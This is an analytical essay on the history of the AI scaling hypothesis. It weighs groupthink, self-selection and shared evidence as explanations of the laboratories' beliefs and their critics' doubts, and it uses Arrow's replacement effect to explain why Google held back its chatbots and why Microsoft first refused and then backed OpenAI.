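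Kaplan and colleagues' compute formula shows how much depends on that willingness:

| Growth in training compute | Fall in loss each year |
|---|---|
| 11.5 times a year, as OpenAI measured for 2012 to 2018 | 11% |
| 5 times a year, Epoch AI's later figure | 8% |
| 1.4 times a year, a fixed budget with chips doubling every two years | 2% |

If budgets stopped growing and methods stayed the same, loss would improve at about a quarter of its recent rate. Ord's point is therefore a prediction about money as much as about computing, and people who doubt the trend will last can watch whether budgets keep growing.

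Scaling looks worst when measured by loss. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days, which is about 3.6-fold growth each year, while training compute grew about fivefold. The horizon therefore grew nearly in proportion to compute, though better methods and better data also contributed. This makes Ord's argument stronger as a warning about what happens when spending slows than as a claim that the spending achieved little.

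Researchers can't easily separate the effect of time from the effect of effort in the record of other technologies. Wright's law, an alternative to Moore's law, relates a product's cost to the total number of units made rather than to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from the two laws and found that in the vast majority of cases they were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. The two laws predict much the same thing when production grows steadily. Their predictions would differ only if production stopped growing, and researchers have had no such period to study in AI since 2021.

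In November 2026, after its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, METR published evidence that the relation between resources and progress might be changing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's own index of test scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If so, AI has begun to do some of the work that keeps the trend going.

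That conclusion is tentative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

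The data may not show a steeper trend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says he thinks the unreleased models in METR's report rule that reading out. But a jump and a lasting change of slope look very similar for the first year, and outsiders can't test the unreleased models.

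### What Amodei meant by the "end of the exponential"

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that "we are near the end of the exponential." He meant that exponential progress had brought the models close to matching highly capable people at most intellectual work, and he was surprised that the public hadn't noticed how close this was. A doubter might misread the remark as an admission that progress was about to level off, but Amodei still described the models' ability as growing exponentially.

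He was making a claim about where human ability lies on the logistic curve, without specifying the ceiling, K. The phrase assumes only that the ceiling is above human level. Doubters who expect a plateau mostly place it below that level, at least for work that can't be checked automatically. METR's time horizons can't show which view is right, because they would look much the same under either one until the curve began to bend.

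## Groupthink in the labs and among their critics

Nobody could tell from the measured curves how far scaling would take AI, so both sides relied partly on judgement, which colleagues easily influence. Critics of the laboratories said that a small, like-minded circle in San Francisco had talked itself into believing in scaling. Supporters of scaling said that academic researchers dismissed the idea because their colleagues did.

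### Janis's theory

The psychologist Irving Janis set out his theory of groupthink in a 1972 book about how capable American leaders and their advisers made disastrous decisions. He studied the failure to prepare Pearl Harbor for attack, the crossing into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared these with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Janis concluded that members of a close group can care so much about agreeing that they stop examining alternatives.

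Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, list the conditions under which he expected this to happen:

- the members are strongly attached to the group;
- they have little contact with outside experts;
- they gather and weigh information poorly;
- their leader pushes a preferred answer;
- they are under stress, doubt themselves, and see little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's.

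Janis also described eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that the group can't fail and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and think of their opponents as stupid or wicked. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some shield the group from unwelcome information, and Janis called these members mindguards. The group then considers too few options and overlooks the risks of the one it prefers.

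### How well the theory has held up

The idea of groupthink became popular much faster than psychologists tested it. The word was in a Webster's dictionary by 1975, but Turner and Pratkanis found fewer than two dozen empirical studies from the first 25 years. In laboratory experiments, groups whose leaders told them to limit discussion did so, as expected. It made little difference how close the members were, and the experiments rarely produced the bad decisions that the theory predicts. No study had confirmed the whole chain from the conditions through the symptoms to a defective decision. More than a decade later, Rose (2011) reviewed the research again in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* and found that psychologists had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables, with mixed results.

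Historical cases give the theory more support. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a study in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten government decisions with a profile of ideal groupthink. The comparison confirmed how Janis had classified his own cases. It also suggested that faults in a group's organisation and procedures led to groupthink, while close ties between members mattered little. Clark McCauley, who re-examined Janis's cases, thought the best predictors of groupthink were isolation, similar members and a leader who promotes a particular view.

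McCauley also distinguished people who publicly go along with a group they privately doubt from people who come to share its beliefs. He found private doubt in two of the six groupthink decisions he examined and sincere belief in the other four. A confidential poll could therefore expose some cases of groupthink but would miss most.

In one case from Esser's review, the jury in the trial of the car maker John DeLorean met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead, who studied the jury, attributed this mainly to its methodical way of reaching a decision.

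A serious weakness of these historical studies is that Janis developed his theory from decisions he already knew had ended badly. Anyone who looks for suppressed doubts after a disaster will probably find some, because almost every large decision has doubters. Turner and Pratkanis suggest that scholars accepted the theory partly because of the kind of conformity it describes. A critic of a laboratory therefore needs some sign that pressure to agree kept its members from looking properly at the alternatives, in addition to evidence that they were close and agreed with one another.

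### Other reasons for agreement

People in a group may agree for reasons that involve no pressure at all. They may have joined because they already held the view, which is self-selection. They may have copied the conclusion of someone they respect without checking it. Or they may all have seen the same evidence and drawn the same reasonable conclusion from it. Each cause should leave different traces:

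| Cause of agreement | What an observer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Groupthink | People who raise doubts pay a price for it, and others stop raising them |
| Self-selection | Members held the view before they joined |
| Copying | Opinions follow a few respected people and change when those people change theirs |
| Shared evidence | People with no ties to the group come to the same view when they see the evidence |

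Self-selection can widen the gap in opinion between two organisations even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 10 of an incumbent's 100 researchers believe in scaling, as do 5 of a start-up's 10. If five of the incumbent's believers move to the start-up, the share of believers falls from 10 to 5 per cent at the incumbent and rises from 50 to 67 per cent at the start-up. An outsider might mistake the start-up's growing agreement for groupthink.

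The causes can also work together. A lab might attract believers, show them impressive results that outsiders haven't seen, and then make it awkward for them to voice doubts. Finding one cause doesn't rule out the others, but each other cause an observer can confirm leaves less to attribute to groupthink.

### The charge against the laboratories

A sympathetic reviewer describes the social world around the laboratories well in American Affairs. *Between Hype and History* reviews *The Scaling Era*, Patel's book of interviews with people who build and study AI. According to the reviewer, many researchers and executives at the leading companies know one another from university, earlier jobs or house parties, and many live within a few miles of each other. All seven founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI. News and ideas travel through private messages, shared documents and informal blogs.

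The reviewer admires Patel's book but calls it "a community talking to itself". It has no interview with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks large language models are a dead end, or with Gary Marcus, who has long argued that scaling will run into fundamental limits. The main dissenter in the book is François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning. After the book came out, Patel interviewed two more cautious researchers, Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton, but the reviewer thinks even they differ from the believers mainly over how big and how fast the change will be.

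This describes the 2020s, when the companies were already rich and famous. OpenAI was still very small in 2017, and the review contains little about how its staff argued with one another. Its small size could have made it easier for staff to go along with a few strong personalities, or easier to speak up. The description fits self-selection and copying as well as it fits groupthink.

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) treats OpenAI's commitment to scale as more than a technical conclusion. If she is right, measurements alone can't explain how firmly the company's staff believed in it. Hao had earlier reported that the staff voted each year on when AGI would arrive, and their guesses varied widely. This is some evidence against groupthink, because people under strong pressure to agree would probably have given more similar answers. But half of the guesses were still within 15 years, which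 outsiders would have found surprisingly early.

Other critics focus on effective altruism and rationalism, two movements with many supporters in and around the labs. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available, and some consider the risks of advanced AI one of the most urgent problems. Rationalists are a mostly online community interested in reasoning well, often by putting probabilities on their beliefs. Members of either movement had probably encountered the idea of transformative AI long before they saw a scaling curve.

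The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres include both movements in a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI rests on values rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and that its members use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, instead of trying to build one system that does everything.

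If Gebru and Torres are right, the people who wanted AGI had similar values and a reason to hope that some method would achieve it. That would help explain why they noticed scaling early and judged it generously. But their paper is mostly about whether anyone should build AGI and who the attempt would harm. The history of an idea doesn't show whether it is false, and a language model's loss falls at the same rate whatever its developers believe about the future of humanity. A shared ideology is one of the conditions for groupthink, but critics would still have to show how it affected people's judgement.

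An opponent of AI regulation complains more directly about closed minds in From the New World's *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns*. He had attended effective altruists' conferences around 2022 and describes the views there as "remarkably untouched by evidence". When he cited published findings that progress was slowing, people answered with hypothetical cases, such as AI that improves itself.

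The same writer says that the effective altruists invited him to disagree with them and paid for his travel, which groups that shield their members from criticism don't usually do. They could still have ignored what he said, but the way he argued makes it hard to tell whether they did. In late 2024 he took reports of a scaling "wall" as proof that he had been right all along, but AI's measured abilities improved rapidly over the following year. The people he argued with may have ignored good evidence or correctly judged it to be weak.

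### The laboratories' defence

Defenders of the labs reply that people there argue constantly. The American Affairs reviewer describes a culture in which people try to reason from first principles instead of deferring to consensus, and don't hold an idea's strangeness against it. Patel's interviewees disagreed sharply about whether scaling was enough and which risks mattered most. Their guesses for when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2040, and some refused to guess. The reviewer thinks mere hype would have produced more uniform answers.

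This is reasonable evidence against a group that enforces a single view. It is weaker evidence of independent thought, because people can argue about details while sharing the most important assumption. Someone who expected AGI in 2026 and someone who expected it in 2039 both thought it would arrive within a working lifetime. A taste for strange ideas can also become a convention, so that people who find an idea too strange feel out of place.

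The proponents' methods are a better defence against the charge of groupthink. Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their formula would fail, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss while the forecast could still be proved wrong. A group that only wanted reassurance would have had little reason to set itself such tests. The tests resemble the methodical procedure that seems to have protected the DeLorean jury, and they make groupthink a poor explanation of the belief that loss would keep falling.

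Agreement about how soon capable models would transform society deserves more suspicion than agreement about scaling curves, whether the people agreeing work at a laboratory or a university. No curve had shown how quickly that change would happen, and people who were wrong about it might not find out for decades. In the meantime, they could learn what others thought much more easily than they could check their own view.

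### The charge against the doubters

Gwern's case that the majority had conformed begins with the reception of GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern wrote that researchers showed remarkably little interest in the model's announcement, that much of the public discussion was dismissive, and that the field's disdain for scaling was visible on Twitter. Critics had made much the same complaints about OpenAI's earlier demonstrations, from GPT-1 onwards, and Gwern thought the repeated successes should have made them reconsider.

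Gwern also objected that respected experts listed the ways a new idea might fail without considering how it might work, made no numerical predictions that could be proved wrong, and didn't say what would change their minds. Eminent people had predicted in 2014, 2015 and 2016 that brute force would not work, and Gwern knew of few who later admitted a mistake. In Gwern's view, the experts mainly wanted to remain respectable, so they would have said the same things whether or not scaling worked.

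That would be damaging if it were true of most researchers, but Gwern was an opponent describing the loudest critics. Contempt on Twitter could well have discouraged younger researchers from working on scaling, but the essay gives no example of anyone who kept quiet because of it. A critic can also be rude about an idea after examining it carefully. Gwern was just as harsh, describing OpenAI's rivals as too hidebound and philosophically mistaken ever to admit fault. Janis listed that kind of contempt for opponents among his symptoms of groupthink, but Gwern was writing alone under a pseudonym, so a single symptom is weak evidence of groupthink.

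The history of neural networks gives the charge of groupthink more weight. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published mathematical proofs that the simplest networks, with one layer of adjustable connections, could not perform certain basic tasks. Many AI researchers concluded that the whole approach was finished, although the proofs did not cover networks with several layers. In a 1996 study, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the proofs had not forced this conclusion. He thought it prevailed because a rival approach, which represented knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, was becoming established, and its supporters had the funding and authority to make their interpretation the official one. After neural networks revived in the 1980s, researchers began to tell the story differently.

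Neural networks remained unfashionable for long periods afterwards. Gwern estimates that in 2010 everyone who really believed in deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room. According to Gwern, the rest of the field regarded people such as Sutskever, Legg and Amodei as deluded fanatics. Gwern was once sceptical too, and on first becoming interested in AI in 2004 thought that the case for scaling "smacked of numerology".

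The history of neural networks shows that most of a field can undervalue an approach for decades, partly for social reasons, but not that most of the field was doing so in 2020. By then neural networks dominated AI, and many people who doubted the scaling hypothesis worked with them, so they weren't defending a rival method as the symbolic researchers had been. People are also much more likely to remember rejected ideas that later succeeded than the many that failed, so the example of neural networks makes a minority view seem more likely to be right than it usually is.

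### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

The 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues is the best check on both charges, because it asked language researchers what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. Everyone counted in the results had written at least two recent papers for the field's main publications. Of these respondents, 73 per cent were academics and 22 per cent worked in industry. More than a third had heard about the survey through Twitter, which Michael and colleagues considered a likely source of bias.

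The survey's largest gap between actual and supposed opinion concerned the strong claim that scaling would be enough. Respondents guessed on average that 47 per cent would accept it, but 17 per cent did. The statement allowed for any computing power and data that might exist this century, so the cost of training in 2022 was not much of a reason to reject it. Respondents also overestimated support for scaling on a related question, though by less. The average guess was that 58 per cent thought the field focused too much on scale, when 72 per cent did.

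Part of the gap may come from the way people guessed. They chose one of five ranges, from 0–20 to 80–100 per cent, and someone with no idea would naturally choose the middle one. Such guesses would pull the average towards 50 and make any unpopular view look more popular than it was. But this can't explain all the results. Half of the respondents thought that language technology would need explicit linguistic structure to solve some important problems, and the average guess for that view was at least 12 points too low. Uncertain guesses would have left that average near 50, so researchers did overestimate their colleagues' faith in scale.

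The survey results count against the claim that doubters were conforming. These researchers believed their field was about evenly divided, so they saw no majority view to conform to, and most of them still rejected the strong claim about scaling. If they had only been pretending to doubt it to fit in, private support for scaling in the survey should have been higher than people expected, but it was much lower.

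The survey answers don't rule out every kind of conformity. Researchers may have sincerely absorbed their doubts from teachers and colleagues, as most of the groups in McCauley's cases did. They may also have cared more about a few close colleagues than about the whole field. And the survey took place two years after GPT-3, when large models were constantly in the news. A researcher who liked scaling may have felt much more alone in 2020.

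The answers also suggest that the doubters were not a unified group. People who thought the field focused too much on scale were somewhat more likely to think that private companies had too much influence. The correlation was 0.43 (1 would mean that the two answers always moved together). Some may have distrusted scaling partly because they distrusted the companies doing it. But none of the correlations was very strong, and Michael and colleagues warned against sorting people into clean groups of optimists and pessimists.

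The survey is weaker evidence about the laboratories, whose staff made up an unknown and probably small part of the sample. It does show that most of the profession disagreed with the proponents of scaling, so they were not following the majority. Within a laboratory, however, the opinion of colleagues there mattered more than that of the profession. Overestimating the popularity of scaling may also have misled both sides. Proponents could have thought they were winning an argument that most of the field had not accepted, and doubters could have felt they were resisting a fashion when they were the large majority.

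### How much a headcount is worth

Both sides could cite many informed people who agreed with them, but that agreement is weak evidence when those people are likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose n people each estimate some quantity, such as the year AGI will arrive. Their errors are equally large on average, with variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the group's average estimate is then

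σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the errors were independent, the average of m people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would do as well as the group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 people whose errors correlate at 0.3, m is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Their average is about as reliable as the average of three people whose errors are independent.

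| People asked | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

Asking more people soon stops helping, because m can never exceed 1/ρ. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among either proponents or doubters. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in conversation, makes 100 people equivalent to about 17 independent ones.

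The same arithmetic applies to the critics. At a correlation of 0.3, the survey's 327 respondents also provide only about as much evidence as 3.3 independent people. They read many of the same papers, test their models on the same benchmarks and review one another's work. Such influences seem to matter. When Michael and colleagues asked whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, 61 per cent of respondents in the United States said it could, compared with 31 per cent in Europe. Some of that difference may come from what people mean by "understand", but the evidence itself probably doesn't vary so much between continents.

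Pressure to conform can make people's errors correlate, but so can honest reliance on the same misleading curve. The formula therefore can't detect groupthink, only measure how little the agreement adds. It also assumes that everyone is equally well informed, whereas some people at OpenAI had seen things in 2019 that nobody outside had. Their testimony deserved more weight as a result, though the first few accounts carried most of the information.

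A person trying to learn from the debate would do best to ask people on both sides. If errors correlate at 0.3 within each side and not at all between them, 100 proponents and 100 doubters together give as much information as about 6.5 independent people, compared with 3.3 for 200 proponents.

### Looking for independent judgement

The most useful evidence against groupthink would be people who came to believe in scaling without contact with the group. A few people reached at least parts of the belief that way. In 1998, 17 years before OpenAI existed, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued from the falling price of computers that enough computing power to rival a human would become affordable in the 2020s, and that progress in AI would then speed up. Hestness and colleagues also published their curves before OpenAI did, but they were not completely isolated from the group, since they cited Amodei's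 earlier work at Baidu. Their results support the claim about loss but not the larger hopes that OpenAI attached to it.

Sutskever and Amodei both worked at Google before Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and Amodei joined it in 2016. If Gwern is right about their early faith in large neural networks, this was partly self-selection, with believers leaving an incumbent for a place that shared their views. But they can't have joined OpenAI for its language models, because it had none and was still working mainly on reinforcement learning in 2017. They probably arrived with a general sympathy for large networks and came to believe in language models after seeing how GPT-1 and GPT-2 behaved.

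Self-selection probably explains more about the people who came later. By 2020 anyone applying to OpenAI knew what the company believed, and someone who thought language models were a dead end had little reason to apply. Anthropic's founders still believed in scaling when they left OpenAI to start a new company. Their departure shows that people could break with OpenAI's leaders, but it doesn't show that someone could doubt scaling and stay. There is no well-known public case of a senior researcher at either company in those years who openly rejected the scaling hypothesis and kept a prominent position. Such people may have gone unnoticed, or may never have joined.

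Changes of mind are easier to find than groupthink, and most followed new results. Gwern suspected numerology in 2004 but wrote in 2020 that the advocates of scaling had been right. DeepMind and Google were building very large language models within two years of GPT-3. Some of that was surely copying, since a company may follow a rival without being convinced. But both companies had their own research traditions, no wish to flatter a competitor and no need for OpenAI's approval, so pressure inside OpenAI can't explain why they built the models. Early test results also led nost, a critic, to concede in 2021 that some abilities could appear suddenly.

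## Incentives and organisation in incumbents and start-ups

Google had built chatbots on large language models well before ChatGPT, but it did not offer one to the public until 2023. Companies act on what they stand to gain or lose as well as on what they believe, so a start-up and an incumbent with the same opinion of a technology may have good reason to do opposite things with it. Groupthink does not easily explain why a company would build something new and then not release it.

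### The replacement effect

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new product replaces one the monopolist already sells. The monopolist gains only the difference between the new income and the old, while the newcomer gains all of the new income. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a bet costs 5 and has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a product worth 100. A start-up with nothing to lose expects to gain

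0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5

An incumbent whose existing income of 60 the product would displace expects to lose 1:

0.1 × (100 − 60) − 5 = −1

Both put the chance of success at 10 per cent, yet the start-up should make the bet and the incumbent should not. A company should make the bet when the chance of success is greater than c/(V − D), where c is the cost, V the product's value and D the income it would displace. That threshold is 5 per cent for the start-up and 12.5 per cent for the incumbent. An onlooker could therefore conclude very little from their choices about which of them believed more in the technology.

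The example assumes that nobody else will launch the product if the incumbent holds back. If a rival is going ahead anyway, and the technology will work for both companies or for neither, the incumbent loses its 60 whenever the technology works, whatever it does. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of 6, and the incumbent should bet if it expects to win more than 50 of the new market's 100. The table assumes it would win 80:

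| Who decides | Expected result of betting | Expected result of not betting |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | +5 | 0 |
| Incumbent, no rival | −1 | 0 |
| Incumbent, rival going ahead | −3 | −6 |

So the replacement effect restrains an incumbent only while the incumbent thinks it can hold back without a rival succeeding. Once a rival's product is on sale, the incumbent should hurry to launch its own.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

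Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began building a chatbot called Meena as a side project around 2018. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Google first described Meena publicly in a 2020 research paper and said it had learned from 40 billion words of social-media conversation. The team wanted to release Meena at least to a limited group, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, then a product manager on the project, said that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

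Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced the company's AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work for the American military. Some staff also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into producing messages that supported Hitler.

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, then joined De Freitas. The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Pichai showed an audience two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. The team behind Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users, tried using LaMDA to answer questions, but executives would not approve a public version.

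De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character Technologies. Pichai had personally asked them to stay, without promising to release LaMDA. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company again considered a release, for May 2022, but dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy among the staff.

Google had reason to hesitate. Search advertising brought in most of its parent company Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. De Freitas and Shazeer were telling colleagues that chatbots would revolutionise search. If they were right, a successful chatbot might displace the company's main source of income, as in Arrow's argument.

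Most of the worries insiders reported, however, were about a chatbot failing. An offensive or false answer could damage Google's reputation even if the product took no customers from search. In December 2022 an employee asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to the magazine Entrepreneur. Dean also accepted that chat met a real need, according to 9to5Google (2022).

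Dean gave the incentive explanation plainly when he conceded that there was demand and pointed to what Google had to lose. But he was talking to staff who suspected that management had blundered, and caution would reflect better on management than misjudgement. His concern may also have been justified. Google said there was a large gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day, and tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist.

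Google's next move fits the replacement effect well. Microsoft, which had a much smaller search business to lose, was preparing to add OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. In February 2023, the day before Microsoft's announcement, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. It said there was so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google had not solved the problem of false answers in the few months since ChatGPT's release, but it could no longer keep chatbots off the market by withholding its own. Both companies' previews contained factual errors, and Microsoft soon limited the length of Bing's conversations because some had become disturbing.

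### Building a model and releasing it

The replacement effect explains why Google withheld a chatbot better than it explains why Google trained nothing as large as GPT-3 in 2020. A model that stays in the laboratory does not displace any advertising, and Google had a commercial reason to build better language models even if it never released a chatbot, because they could strengthen its existing business. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an internal email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), that models like BERT had just raised one measure of how well Google Search answered questions by ten percentage points. He also called Gmail's automatic sentence completion "scarily good".

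Google could also easily have afforded a model of GPT-3's size. Its co-founder Sergey Brin, in a talk at Stanford in December 2025 published as *Google Origins and AI Futures*, said the company had been developing its own AI chips for about 12 years and had data centres on a scale that few others could match.

Brin's explanation was that Google "underinvested". He said it had not taken the transformer as seriously as it should have when it published the design, and had not necessarily invested in scaling up the computing. He also said Google had been "too scared" to give people chatbots because they "say dumb things". His account suggests that Google did not release chatbots because it feared embarrassment, which is a matter of incentives, and did not build something bigger because it failed to take the transformer seriously, which is a matter of belief.

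The way Google organised research may have contributed too. Brin recalled telling Dean, who was developing neural networks in Brin's division, to do whatever he wanted, and being only mildly interested to hear that the networks could tell cats from dogs. He thought it right to trust technical people. That freedom helped Google's researchers invent a great deal, including the transformer. But a very large training run requires someone to take computing power away from many projects and give it to one, which is harder in a company that lets each group follow its own interests than in a small laboratory with one main project.

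Brin was speaking eight years later, when he knew how well OpenAI had done, and he had not been running Google day to day in 2017. His remarks are still unusually valuable evidence, because he was admitting a mistake by a company he co-founded and partly owns. They count against the idea that Google's leaders fully shared the proponents' belief and held back only to protect profits.

In the same talk, a student asked Brin what would come next once companies ran out of data and computing power. He answered that better algorithms had already contributed more than scaling over the last decade or so, and he called more computing the dessert after the main course. He compared AI to simulating many bodies that attract one another by gravity, where improved methods had outpaced several decades of faster computers.

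This view contradicts Amodei's claim in his memo that clever techniques matter little. If Brin is right, proponents of scaling have given it too much credit, and Google's underinvestment in computing was a smaller mistake than he made it sound. But he offered no figures for AI, and the view suits a company whose traditional strength is research. Better algorithms don't make computing less useful, either. A method that gets the same result from half the computation lets a company train, in effect, twice as large a model on the same budget, so gains from algorithms and computing multiply.

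### Microsoft's early refusals

Microsoft's reasoning is better documented than Google's because Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and the courts released many of the executives' private emails. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. But they show what executives told one another years before anyone knew the outcome.

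Microsoft started supplying OpenAI with discounted computing in 2016. OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million worth of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. It paid $0.24 an hour to use a graphics processor, compared with a list price of $1.15 an hour. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years and justified it in an internal presentation mainly as promotion for Azure. OpenAI then used up the computing in half the expected time.

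In August 2017 Altman asked for far more, about $300 million at list prices. OpenAI wanted to train programs to play the video game Dota 2 in teams of five, and Altman told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that this would be the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* reports that Jason Zander, who ran Azure, replied that the deal would make financial sense only if it directly brought in at least $500 million of extra revenue. His team calculated that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million, which he said made it a "non-starter".

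Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology with Microsoft's Xbox gaming division in return for support. Xbox was interested, but not enough to cover the $35 million to $50 million in computing that OpenAI wanted. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI bought the computing for the Dota project from Google.

Zander was working out whether a customer was worth the discount, which didn't require an opinion about AGI. Other executives did give opinions on AGI. In January 2018 Nadella passed on Musk's claim that OpenAI was on the verge of big breakthroughs. Scott answered that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a "bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable processors. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough.

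Nadella seemed less sure. He wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). Yet he also thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or customers. Zander feared that OpenAI would move to Amazon's cloud, criticise Azure, and then share a major innovation with Microsoft's competitor, which he could worry about even if he thought the innovation unlikely.

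These emails are good evidence of what Microsoft's executives privately thought about OpenAI, because they were writing to one another and had no need to impress investors or journalists. The emails are weaker evidence of what the executives thought about scaling language models, because OpenAI was asking for money to play a video game with reinforcement learning and had not yet released GPT-1. Even someone who strongly believed in large language models might have rejected the proposal.

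### Why Microsoft changed its mind

By June 2019 Scott was giving Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates very different advice. In an email to them, he wrote that it had been "a mistake" to be highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain when they seemed to be competing over game-playing stunts. He began to take them more seriously when they used the computing systems they had built for those projects to make language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. When he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google, he "got very, very worried".

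His main example was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still took about six months to train its own version because its computing systems were inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft started, so by the time Microsoft finished, Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models.

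Scott blamed Microsoft's organisation as well as its machines. The company had very good machine-learning (ML) staff working on Bing, vision and speech, but the core deep-learning teams within those groups were very small, and a lack of resources had also limited their ambitions. More money would not fix this immediately, because the teams would still have to learn how to work at a larger scale. He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, and said it explained why he wanted to invest in OpenAI.

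Confino (2024) writes in Fortune that this email exchange ultimately led Microsoft to start investing in AI. Microsoft had already given OpenAI discounted computing under the 2016 deal, but it had not owned a share of the company.

That same month, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. Their memo became public during the trial, and GeekWire's report on Scott's testimony quotes parts of it. Scott warned the board that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own programme would be slow and risky. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer so demanding that Microsoft would learn what to build by serving it. Hood wrote in July that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would profit mainly from selling it cloud computing.

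None of those reasons depends on the scaling hypothesis. A company could invest for all of them while thinking that language models would never do more than improve search and email. But beliefs about language models seem to have affected Microsoft's choice of partner. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Nadella testified that he and Scott went ahead because they thought OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than the alternatives. He testified years later, as head of a company that Musk was suing, but his account matches what Scott wrote at the time.

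Both the evidence and the terms got better between Microsoft's refusal in early 2018 and its investment in July 2019. Language models had started to improve a competitor's products. Scott had complained in 2018 that Microsoft got nothing from OpenAI except a customer for its processors, but the 2019 agreement gave it exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's computing, a licence to the technology and a capped share of any profits. Because these changes happened together, nobody can say how much each contributed. But the emails show that Microsoft's leaders had not privately agreed with OpenAI all along while waiting for a better price.

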